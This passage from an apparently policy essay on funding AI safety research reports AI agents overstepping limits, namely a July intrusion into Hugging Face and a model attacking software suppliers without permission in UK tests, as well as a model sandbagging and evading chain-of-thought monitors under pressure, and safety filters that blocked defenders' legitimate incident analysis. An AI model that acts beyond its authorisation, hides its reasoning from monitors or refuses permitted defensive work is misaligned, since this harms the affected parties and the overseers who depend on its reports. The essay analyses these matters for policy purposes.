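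OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove confidential details, and the three investigators spent only six days on its premises. Their remit did not include checking OpenAI's claims about detection. They accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI provided free. At that price, CAISI's whole $10 million appropriation would cover the computing for about 25 such investigations, with nothing left for staff.

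Kraprayoon warned in June 2025 that agents might coordinate covertly, and that companies would spend too little on studying this because nobody knew who would be liable. The incident makes the warning look sound. It also gives OpenAI strong reasons to pay for this research itself, so public grants may now be easier to justify for risks that have not yet caused an embarrassing incident.

### A model that is harder to monitor

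The monitors that OpenAI says would have caught the attack read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. They depend on the model writing down what it is doing. On 3 September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

Astra's written reasoning is often shorter and leaves out the evidence a monitor needs, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. Forkast reported that Astra scored 60.9% on a measure of how much a model can control what appears in its reasoning, compared with 16.1% for Sol. AISI tested Astra independently and found that it could solve much harder problems without showing its working.

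*Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes OpenAI documentation explaining that the company tested monitoring both under ordinary conditions and when it deliberately pushed the model to evade the monitors. Under pressure, Astra could underperform on purpose without detection, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. That is reassuring about Astra's usual behavior, but monitors are meant to catch a model that does try to hide something.

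Forkast attributes the change to a new internal design, while OpenAI links it to the model's growing ability to work without writing its steps down and says it is confident that the design isn't responsible. If OpenAI is right, more capable models from other companies may become harder to monitor too.

This means a safety technique can lose value to a funder after the research is finished. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". Research into a substitute is hard to sell to customers, and a grant for it would still be useful if the present method fails. Tests of monitors also need work. In November, AISI showed how one component of these tests can undermine the claim that a monitor is reliable.

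### When better scores don't mean safer models

OpenAI also reported some good news about Astra. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This could be because Astra behaves better or, if the warning system relies on written reasoning, because Astra writes down less of what it is doing.

A related, long-standing problem is that safety scores can rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Ren and colleagues, compared safety tests with tests of general ability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety tests rose with general ability and with the computing power used in training. For example, a model that knows more can score higher on a test that counts true answers, even if it is no more honest. A company could therefore present gains in general ability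 as progress on safety. The MASK test, which Ren and colleagues published in 2025, is designed to separate honesty from knowledge. It checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, so extra knowledge alone should not raise the score.

A funder has to know whether a grant made a model safer or the model would have improved anyway, though users can reasonably care only that it is safer. Chen and colleagues' study separates the two fairly well because it compares each model with itself before and after less than an hour of training, so growth in general ability can't explain much of the gain.

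Comparisons between model generations are weaker evidence. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards and Astra 0%. But OpenAI had also changed its training to discourage this behaviour, so the test may mainly show that Astra learned not to repeat one incident. In AISI's simulations, which tested a different kind of overreach, Astra attacked software suppliers without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) put the rate at 29.2% of runs, against 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off.

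Both results can be correct because the tests measured different behaviour. A funder who pays for results should therefore use several tests, keep at least one secret from the developer, and compare models of similar ability.

### Safety research that speeds up AI

Some safety research makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It began partly as safety research, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT from a model that continued text.

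The automated researchers in Chen and colleagues' study could have the same effect. They propose a training method, measure the result and try again, and nothing restricts them to safety tests. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to obtain. Their check on general ability rejects methods that make the model less able but accepts methods that make it more able.

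Safeguards can also lead a company to release a model it would otherwise hold back. OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability on the company's own scale. Those protections lower the danger from each use, but the release greatly increases the number of uses. Some public funders want wider adoption anyway. The British government presents alignment research partly as a way to build confidence in AI and get more people to use it.

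Safety research can speed up AI development, but this does not make it harmful on balance. Companies have strong commercial reasons to improve their models, so a small grant probably changes the pace of development very little, and it may add a good deal of safety research. The side effect is likely to be largest for general training methods and smaller for monitoring or tests of narrow dangers. No one has measured it, but a funder who assumes it is zero will overestimate the value of some grants.

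### What resilience spending can do

Hugging Face dealt with the July intrusion without knowing which model was behind it. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an alarm system that uses AI to sort real threats from routine noise flagged the break-in. Staff closed the security holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. AI tools helped them analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. The same defences would also have helped against a criminal gang using an open-weight model, which no single country's release rules could stop.

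They limited the damage but did not prevent it. The agents had copied four private code repositories and accessed some internal data over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Technical mitigation also hindered resilience. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigation from an attack. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. Stricter filters may therefore protect some hospitals from amateur attackers but slow recovery at others hit by professionals, unless developers give verified defenders separate access.

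Older attacks suggest that some basic defences save more money than they cost. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted about a third of English hospital trusts. Britain's National Audit Office reported that the infected organisations could have protected themselves with relatively simple action, and Microsoft had issued the relevant update two months earlier. The health department later estimated the cost at £92 million. Preventing one similar attack would therefore save more than the £60 million announced for Britain's Cyber Shield. But updates work only against known weaknesses, and the agents in July exploited unknown ones. Hospitals need good detection and networks divided into separate parts to defend against those, and these measures cost more.

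Disease surveillance also works whatever the cause of an outbreak. In 2022, British health officials found poliovirus in London's sewage and offered an extra vaccine dose to children aged one to nine in the city. No paralysis cases followed there, though some or all of those children might have escaped illness anyway. Surveillance found the virus early, but spending on detection alone achieves much less without a health service that can deliver the vaccine.

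On Shulman and Thornley's figures for Covid-19, a programme costing $1 billion a year would need to reduce the expected damage from pandemics by only one part in 160 to break even. AI may also make pandemics more likely, which would make the programme more valuable. AISI found that current models are up to 90% better than human experts at giving advice on failed laboratory experiments, although good advice alone doesn't make a novice dangerous.

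Jackson argues more broadly that countries which cope better with AI accidents will keep more of AI's benefits, and may overtake countries that developed the technology first. He supports this with four hypothetical futures, which illustrate how resilience could help but don't measure how much. He also cites a 2026 Deloitte survey of companies that use AI, in which only one in five had a mature system for governing autonomous agents. There is plenty of room for improvement, but companies should pay for some of that work themselves.

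The main difficulty is counting the attacks and outbreaks that didn't happen. A government could get better evidence on cyber defence cheaply. It can't equip every hospital at once, so it could choose the order at random and compare break-ins, lost working days and repair bills between hospitals with the new defences and those still waiting.

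## How much evidence should a funder require?

A randomised test of hospital defences could take two years, and by then attackers would have newer models. Funders face this problem with almost every measure against AI risk. The evidence they require should depend on how bad a mistake would be. They should ask for little evidence for a cheap measure that officials can stop, and much more for an expensive or permanent one. Holding every proposal to the same standard can settle the choice between prevention and technical work before anyone has compared them.

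### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

Evidence is hard to get, partly because researchers can't yet reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and partly because companies keep much of what they know about their models secret. Research grants can reduce the scientific uncertainty, but they can't make companies disclose what they know.

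The evidence is much better for some risks than for others. Researchers have good evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of AI's role in cyberattacks, but only modelling, laboratory studies and theory for dangers that depend on future abilities. A funder who pays only for work on well-documented risks will therefore leave out the catastrophes that are the main reason for spending billions.

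### Proof first, precaution first or evidence first

Some people want proof of added risk before governments act. Gavin Newsom, California's governor, argued along these lines in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety protocols before training and made developers liable for harm. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that governments should keep their existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. If a search engine already gives an attacker the same help, restricting a chatbot costs money without protecting anyone. Wallsten adds that premature rules are especially costly in a fast-moving field, because investment and talent organise around them.

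The weak point in measuring marginal risk is the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use different baselines, and they warn that a shifting baseline can hide a rise in total risk. If a rule let each new model be up to 10% riskier than the one before, seven releases could all pass and still nearly double the risk.

Supporters of precaution would reverse the burden of proof. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of policy reports from American states, describes the precautionary principle as requiring a technology's promoters to show that its benefits justify its spread. The state reports hardly considered slowing or refusing AI. Companies have sometimes acted on precaution, though. In 2025 several of them added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

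Precaution makes most sense where harm is permanent, as when a company publishes a model's weights. But precautions can also do harm. Filters meant to prevent misuse stopped Hugging Face's staff from analysing the July break-in. The precautionary principle also does not help a funder with £100 million choose which of several unproven dangers to guard against.

The third camp would pay for evidence now. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish limits on what developers may do with their systems from rules about process, such as duties to register a model or report incidents. They accept that poor understanding can justify postponing limits, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for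 whistleblowers. In February 2025 Britain had only one of the 15, a government institute for AI.

They also argue that the existing evidence is biased. Companies disclose selectively, and Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure. A run of successes can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which launched successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes in a row are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

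Their historical argument is less conclusive. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation, which shows that people can abuse the demand for proof, but not that everyone who makes it is stalling. Casper and colleagues also complain that a 2024 article asking for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy did not disclose the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but its argument could still be right.

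The 2024 article's first author, Rishi Bommasani, has since co-written a fuller account, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report counts modelling, simulations and historical cases as evidence, along with harm that has already happened. It recommends more disclosure by companies, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and reporting of harmful events. Most of these measures are also on Casper and colleagues' list, so the two groups agree more than their dispute over "evidence-based policy" suggests. Neither group says how much evidence would justify an expensive limit, such as refusing a company permission to train a model.

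Critics say the 15 measures would burden developers and lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to take the most demanding measures, and that any later limits would depend on what the information showed. Both replies are reasonable. But when Casper and colleagues call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", they leave out the cost of paying officials to read it.

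### How one standard can pick the winner

Suppose a foundation requires every project to show a measured effect within a three-year grant. An alignment team can easily do this by publishing papers and test scores within months. A group that drafts licensing laws can't, because a law may take longer than three years to pass, and if it works, the result is an accident that doesn't happen. The foundation would keep choosing alignment teams and would end up with better evidence for technical work, a result its own rule had made almost certain.

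If the foundation instead asked each applicant to show that its project could prevent a catastrophe, it would reward claims that nobody can test. Licensing would look strong, because a refused licence stops a dangerous model whatever is wrong with it. The alignment team would have to admit that a better score on ten known faults may not help with an unknown one.

A fairer approach is to ask each applicant, before the grant begins, which early result would show that the project was failing. An alignment method might bring no improvement on a test the team hasn't seen. A licensing project might go two years without any government drafting a law, and large numbers of restricted chips might still get past chip controls. Such a result gives the funder a reason to stop paying, but avoiding it doesn't show that a project prevents harm.

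### The biology trial

Both camps ask for studies of whether AI adds to an existing danger. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran one in a real laboratory in Massachusetts. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

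For eight weeks the participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed them. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or raising it to more than two and a half times the internet group's.

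The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell-culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner, and AI users did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%. They added this analysis after seeing how few people finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered measure.

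The trial's last session was on 22 August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later, on 18 February 2026. Most of the work used models available when the trial began in June, because participants got GPT-5 only two weeks before the end. The models behind most of the results were therefore at least eight months old at publication and are now almost a year and a half old.

A trial this small could not have told a funder who demanded proof of added risk, or one who believed in precaution, anything that would change their decision. The first could have read the result in February and decided to spend nothing, but the trial would probably have found no significant difference even if AI had doubled the odds. The second could have decided to spend because the upper limit was 2.62, and almost any trial of this size would have left that option open.

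The trial is more useful as a reason to adjust an estimate. Four successes against five is about two and a half times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles the odds. A funder who thought both equally likely should have lowered their estimate of the chance of a doubling from 50% to about 30%. The trial also contradicted the predictions of experts and professional forecasters, who in a companion survey had expected success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

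That adjustment applies to novices using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and they warn against reading the result as a worst case. In February, the result was a fair reason to doubt claims that chatbots had already given beginners the skills of virologists, but it was a poor reason to cancel disease surveillance, which also helps against natural outbreaks.

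By the standard formula, a repeat would need about 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as before, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. A cheaper design would use the intermediate steps as the main measure, because far more people reach them.

### When a study is worth its price

The value of information is how much a study is expected to improve a decision. Even a well-conducted study has no value to a funder if it can't change what the funder does.

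Suppose a government is considering a £100 million programme to protect against biological attacks by novices with AI help. If AI gives novices substantial help, the programme will prevent £200 million of harm, and otherwise it will prevent none. Officials put the chance of substantial help at 60%. Funding the programme immediately therefore has an expected benefit of £120 million and an expected net gain of £20 million.

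A perfect study would let officials pay only when the danger is real. They would gain £100 million in six cases out of ten and lose nothing in the other four, an average gain of £60 million. That is £40 million more than they would gain on average without the study, so the study is well worth its £5 million cost.

Real studies are sometimes wrong. If this one is right 80% of the time, there is a 48% chance of a correct yes, which gains £100 million, and an 8% chance of a false yes, which loses £100 million. The average gain is £40 million, £20 million more than without the study. If the study is right only 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because even after a negative answer the chance of a real danger would be 50%. The programme breaks even at that point, so officials would have no reason to cancel it. The study has to be right more than 65% of the time to justify its £5 million price.

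A study's value also depends on how confident the officials are beforehand. If they were already 95% sure that the danger was real, even a perfect study would be worth only £5 million, exactly what it costs.

Suppose the programme would prevent harm evenly over ten years. Each year of delay would then also lose £20 million of benefit if the danger is real. The figures below include the cost of the study.

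| Choice | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Fund the whole programme now | £20.0 million |
| Run a study that is right 80% of the time, with no delay | £35.0 million |
| Wait one year for that study | £25.4 million |
| Wait two years for that study | £15.8 million |
| Spend £20 million now to keep the programme on schedule, run the study, then continue or stop | £26.2 million |

Waiting one year for a study is better than paying immediately, but after about 19 months the delay loses more than the study saves. Hong and colleagues took almost eight months from the first session to publication, not counting planning and recruitment.

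The last row is the best choice if the study takes two years. Officials start the slow work, such as hiring and buying equipment, and lose £20 million if the study's results are negative. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) recommends a similar approach, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state their uncertainties, monitor the results and revise. Starting early works only if officials are willing to stop the programme, which by the time the study ends will have staff and suppliers who want it to continue.

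A study is worth much less when the harm can't be reversed. Research on whether to restrict an open-weight model is worth little if the company publishes the weights before the research ends. Studying a measure beforehand is worth more when the measure is hard to reverse, as a new licensing system might be.

On these invented figures, even the biology trial could have changed a decision. If "substantial help" means doubling a novice's odds of success, the trial would have lowered an official's starting estimate of 60% to about 38%, below the 50% at which the programme breaks even. But the programme would have to deal with the models of the next ten years, so results from mid-2025 should have lowered the estimate by less.

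### Agreeing on the trigger in advance

People who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does. An if-then commitment states in advance what action a particular finding will trigger. Several developers include such commitments in their safety frameworks. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, such as a model's ability to give serious help with a weapon.

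The biology trial shows how much a trigger's wording matters. A trigger requiring a significant difference in the main measure would not have fired, but one requiring an 80% probability of any benefit, based on the pooled estimate, would have. Both sound sensible, but anyone choosing between them after February would have known which one would fire.

Companies can also rewrite their own triggers. According to Wallsten, Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for delaying development only if the company is the frontrunner and judges the risk of catastrophe to be significant. He also cites a study which found that OpenAI's framework lets its chief executive override safety decisions.

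In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that companies shouldn't set these thresholds at all. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. He thought that in a democracy, technologists should measure a risk and society should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, he recommended an upper limit of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. His principle applies to AI better than his number does, since nobody can yet estimate an AI system's chance of causing a death nearly that precisely. Legislators could still decide what kind of finding is serious enough to act on.

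A public funder could write a stronger trigger than the companies have. Someone independent of the developers would test current models against a threshold set before the results came in. The money would already be set aside, so a positive result wouldn't start a new budget negotiation. The agreement would also need a rule for what happens if the test is never run, because anyone who wants to avoid the trigger could delay the test. For example, it could release the first £20 million automatically if nobody has produced a valid result within 18 months.

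## What does public money displace, and who else could pay?

A public grant for AI safety may pay for work that a company would have funded anyway. It also uses researchers and legislative time that could have gone elsewhere. Public money displaces the least private money when it funds work that companies gain nothing from, and the clearest example is enforcing rules against them. Developers could pay for much more than they do, but every way of charging them has weaknesses.

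### Ten million pounds that add three

Additionality is the share of funded work that would not have happened without the grant. Suppose a government puts £10 million into a research area where developers would otherwise have spent £7 million. If the developers then withdraw their money, the grant adds only £3 million of research. Its additionality is 30%, and each extra pound of research costs taxpayers £3.33.

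The companies still have their £7 million, which they may spend on another safety problem or on training a larger model. If they train a larger model, the grant has helped to fund the danger it was meant to reduce.

If developers would have spent £7 million on an area anyway, a £10 million grant that replaces their spending adds only £3 million of work. In an area where they would have spent only £1 million, the same grant adds £9 million, so research there needs to be only a third as valuable per pound to be as good a use of the money. A funder who ranks projects purely by promise will tend to pick the ones that companies also find promising, so their money will add less.

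Companies don't always withdraw their funding when a public grant arrives. If they keep spending, the area gets £17 million, and the value of the grant depends on what the second team learns that the first does not. A grant can also bring forward work that a company would have done three years later, which matters when models improve every few months.

Public spending on upstream prevention displaces almost no other funding, because no developer would pay officials to refuse it a licence. The spending could still be wasted if the office it funds is ineffective. Rules can also require what companies would do anyway. A law that requires safety frameworks changes little at a company that already publishes one, until the company wants to stop.

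### What developers spend on safety

Published accounts don't separate safety from other work. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic's costs in 2025 were $9.7 billion. About $4.1 billion went on computing for research and development, $2.7 billion on running models for customers and $2.9 billion on staff. The research computing and staff figures include an unknown amount for safety research.

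Staff numbers give a better idea. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that about 200 people there work on safety, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). His count included the teams that build guardrails, run evaluations, do alignment research and write the rules for how models should behave. Some of these people do work that any company selling a chatbot would need.

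If each of the 200 costs $1 million a year, which is only a guess, OpenAI spends $200 million a year on them, more than twice AISI's budget. Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. She called the investment in these roles a rounding error next to the money spent on making systems more powerful.

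Lack of money doesn't explain the imbalance at Anthropic. The company had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times as much as a year earlier, according to *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026). Its operating loss was $693 million. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put its cash on hand at about $131 billion.

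Its willingness to spend is harder to judge. Anthropic disclosed in its filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. But Mowshowitz reads the filing as playing down the company's readiness to bear real costs for safety, and notes that Anthropic will slow its work only if the whole industry does. Job advertisements suggest that hiring is shifting towards sales. According to Epoch AI, sales and related roles rose in a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. These figures don't show how current staff spend their time.

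### Safety work that sells

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) covers 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. For each research area, it assesses whether the work would improve a company's reputation, help the company comply with regulation or make its products more useful. The table shows seven of the paper's eleven areas.

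| Research area | Share of papers | Developers' reasons to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | 39% | Strong: makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability (explaining a model's inner workings) | 24% | Mixed: attracts researchers and may improve designs, but customers barely notice |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 13% | Strong: allows use in high-stakes settings |
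| Safety evaluations | 11% | Strong: helps satisfy regulators, but easy tests suit the company |
| Safety by design (new kinds of AI with stronger guarantees) | 3% | Weak: does nothing for current products |
| Model organisms (small models built to misbehave, for study) | 1% | Weak: may cause alarm and legal trouble |
| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0% | Weak to mixed: hard to say whose fault a failure is |

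Delaney and colleagues expected the last three areas to progress slowly without outside money. They also argued that companies have a legal reason to avoid research on model organisms. If a company learns from such research that its products may be unsafe, a court is more likely to find it negligent after an accident.

The count of company papers leaves out unpublished work, and it probably understates robustness research, because publishing a defence can help attackers. It is also more than two years old, and OpenAI has had its own reasons to study how agents interact since the Hugging Face break-in. A British research agency had already put £59 million into safety by design in 2024, so more public money there may add less than the small number of company papers suggests.

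It is risky for a public funder to leave interpretability to industry. Most of the papers on it came from Anthropic, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than a commercial motive. Its priorities could change with new shareholders.

Evaluations deserve public money even where companies already pay for them, because a test that a developer wrote for its own model is less useful to the public than one written by somebody with no stake in the result. Additionality measures how much extra work gets done, so it doesn't account for this difference.

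### Does public research crowd out private research?

Many economists think worries about displacement are exaggerated. A company that pays for a discovery can't keep all the benefit, because rivals learn from it, so companies spend less on research than would be best for society. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) applies this argument to AI safety, where research has large upfront costs and results that spread easily, and concludes that exploratory work is probably undersupplied. If companies are neglecting this work, a grant for it displaces little private spending.

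*Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and argues that public research draws in private money. On this view, governments pay for early ideas and companies turn them into products. CSIS points out that federal agencies paid for some of the first AI programs in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and medical diagnosis systems in the 1970s. The American government spent about $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal 2025, while private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024.

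That history shows that governments paid first, when companies had little interest, but not what happens when a grant enters a field where companies already spend billions. *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* offers more relevant evidence. Its publisher, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group that wants Congress to fund research on reliable AI. The group says that spending by the National Institutes of Health increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment.

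Drug companies build on public research because they can patent and sell what they develop from it, but a method for detecting deceptive AI models may have no buyer. Public funding is therefore likely to attract the most private money for safety research with commercial uses, which companies would also be most willing to fund themselves. Funders of research that nobody can sell should expect little private money to follow and plan to pay for the later stages too.

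### The same few people

Money adds safety work only if people are available to do it. According to Fortune (2025), some top researchers at OpenAI could earn more than $10 million a year, and the company had reportedly offered retention bonuses of over $2 million to stop people leaving for a rival. IFP's costing for CAISI uses a salary of $195,200, which is the top of the ordinary federal scale and about one-fiftieth of $10 million. IFP says CAISI would have to use special pay authorities to hire senior researchers and team leaders.

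Additionality applies to people as well as money. Suppose a grant hires 20 researchers, of whom 12 leave other safety jobs and eight come from outside the field. The field gains only eight researchers, though the grant pays for 20. Funding doctoral training adds more people but takes years. Automated researchers may ease the shortage of people to work on faults that already have good tests.

Fortune also reported that Google DeepMind was enforcing clauses that bar some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months, on full pay and with no work to do. A public institute might be able to get experienced staff more cheaply by borrowing these researchers, if their contracts allow it.

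Upstream prevention needs many of the same people as technical safety work. An official who decides whether a model is too dangerous to release must understand the tests, and engineers who could verify an international agreement could instead build monitors for AI systems. If a government expands both kinds of work at once, its offices may compete for the same candidates.

### Other bills and other sciences

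Prevention takes up more legislative time than research. A research agency can award grants under existing law, while a licensing system needs a bill, hearings and votes. Saxena counted 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but by early December Congress hadn't settled even its annual spending bills. A bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again.

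No one has estimated the value of this time. Combining measures in one bill could save some of it, although a larger bill also gives more people something to oppose.

Other science may lose money too. In March 2026 the Department of Energy announced $293 million for the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific problems. The president's 2027 request would cut the National Science Foundation's budget from about $8.8 billion to $4.0 billion, a reduction about 16 times the Genesis funding. *Trump's $293 Million Bet to Supercharge Science Faces Spending Headwinds* (Liu, 2026) quotes a former White House science official who welcomed the new programme but worried about the cut.

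The two sums belong to different agencies, so the programme did not cause the proposed cut, which only Congress can make. The cut matters for AI safety because universities train future researchers. A scholar at the University of North Carolina told Liu that a lack of funding had limited his computer science department to three graduate research scholars from 2024. That shortage began before the 2027 request, but a cut of more than half would make it worse. There could then be fewer people to apply for AI safety grants, even if a government increased them.

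### What a year's delay costs

A pause or strict licensing also postpones any benefits AI would bring. In a 2024 paper, Jones asked what risk people should accept if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year but carried a one-time chance of killing everyone. He found that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality.

A simplified calculation, using figures from his later paper on spending, shows why. Jones values the remaining 40 years of a typical American's life at 180 years of present consumption, or 4.5 for each year lived. His formula for the satisfaction people get in a year is then 5.5 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. A year of life therefore can't be worth more than 5.5 however rich people become, but there is no such limit on the gain from extra years.

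The table compares each case with ordinary growth of 2% a year and an unchanged lifespan. It gives no weight to future generations and doesn't discount later years.

| What AI does | Largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking |
|---|---|
| Raises growth to 10% a year | 8% |
| Also gives each person 10 more years | 27% |
| Also gives each person 40 more years | 55% |

These percentages show that the case for speed rests mainly on medicine. They are not a guide to policy, because no rich country has sustained 10% growth for decades, and anyone who cares about future generations should accept far less risk.

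The same formula also gives the loss from delay. If AI would raise growth to 10%, each person loses the equivalent of about 0.8 years of present consumption by waiting a year. A one-year pause would then have to lower the chance of extinction by about 0.4 percentage points to be worthwhile, which is more than a third of Jones's baseline risk of 1%. If AI raised growth only to 3%, a reduction of about 0.1 points would be enough.

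By comparison, Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures imply that a $10 billion research programme breaks even at 0.0015 points. The two calculations treat the future differently, so the ratio is rough, but a general pause clearly has to achieve far more than a research programme to break even. The threshold is much lower for a rule that holds back one dangerous model while others stay on sale than for a general pause. A pause also does little for safety unless somebody uses the time to make the systems safer, so its value depends partly on the research budget.

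Economists disagree about the right speed. Jones cites work by Acemoglu and Lensman, who show that adopting a transformative technology later can be best if its harms are irreversible. He also cites Aschenbrenner and Trammell, who suggest that growing faster to get through the dangerous period sooner may be best.

### Audits and levies

A government can free some of its own money by making developers pay for their own supervision. Illinois's frontier law requires independent audits. The outside investigation of OpenAI's July incident used $400,000 of computing. If five developers each paid for four audits a year at that price, they would together take on $8 million in annual costs. CAISI could then spend its money on checking the auditors.

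An auditor who depends on the company being audited for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. Delaney and colleagues make the same point about paid evaluators. A regulator could assign auditors and pay them from a common fund, but it would still need its own expert staff.

A levy would raise money more directly. If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched that of the first half, its revenue for the year would be $32.6 billion. A 0.26% charge on that revenue would cover the $84 million that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI needs. Britain's gambling levy is a precedent. Since April 2025, it has charged operators between 0.1% and 1.1% of what they win from customers, and the money funds research, prevention and treatment.

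A levy suits upstream prevention particularly well, since no company would volunteer to pay for licensing officers. But the legislature can cancel out the gain by cutting the agency's appropriation as the levy grows, and the agency may come to depend on the companies it oversees. Developers may also cut their own safety budgets by the amount they pay, so the levy, like public funding, could displace private safety spending.

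### A tax on AI chips

The chip tax that Jones suggests would be fairly easy to collect because few companies design the chips. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. If chips made up half of that and sellers passed on the whole tax, a 1% rate would cost Anthropic about $90 million a year at that pace, and other large developers would pay similar or greater sums.

The tax would also discourage training runs, so it is a weak form of upstream prevention. The two aims conflict, because a 1% tax would raise money but slow almost nobody, while a rate high enough to slow developers would shrink the chip sales that provide the revenue. The tax would also fall on hospitals and weather services that use the same chips, and miss the chips already in data centres. Buyers could move new data centres abroad unless other countries taxed chips too.

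The 25% fee on Nvidia's H200 sales to China shows how unreliable such revenue can be. So few chips have shipped that the fee cannot have raised much.

Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that AI-specific taxes are a risk to its business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026).

### Liability and matched funding

Liability payments go to the injured rather than the treasury, so liability frees public funds only if the fear of lawsuits leads companies to do safety work that governments would otherwise buy. That incentive is limited because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic's $131 billion would cover less than 1% of the $16 trillion that Covid-19 cost the United States.

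Compulsory insurance could turn developers' fear of liability into a regular payment. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes that developers join an insurance pool, run either by insurers together or by the developers themselves. Members would share the cost of safety research that benefits them all, which addresses the worry that rivals would get it for free. But insurers would not fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products they cover, so safety by design would still need public money.

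Under matched funding, the government adds a pound for every pound a company gives. The proposed foundation for NIST could take company money for fellowships, which would help with the shortage of people. If companies choose the topics, however, public money will also go to research with commercial value. Putting the money in a common pool and letting the government choose the topics would prevent that.

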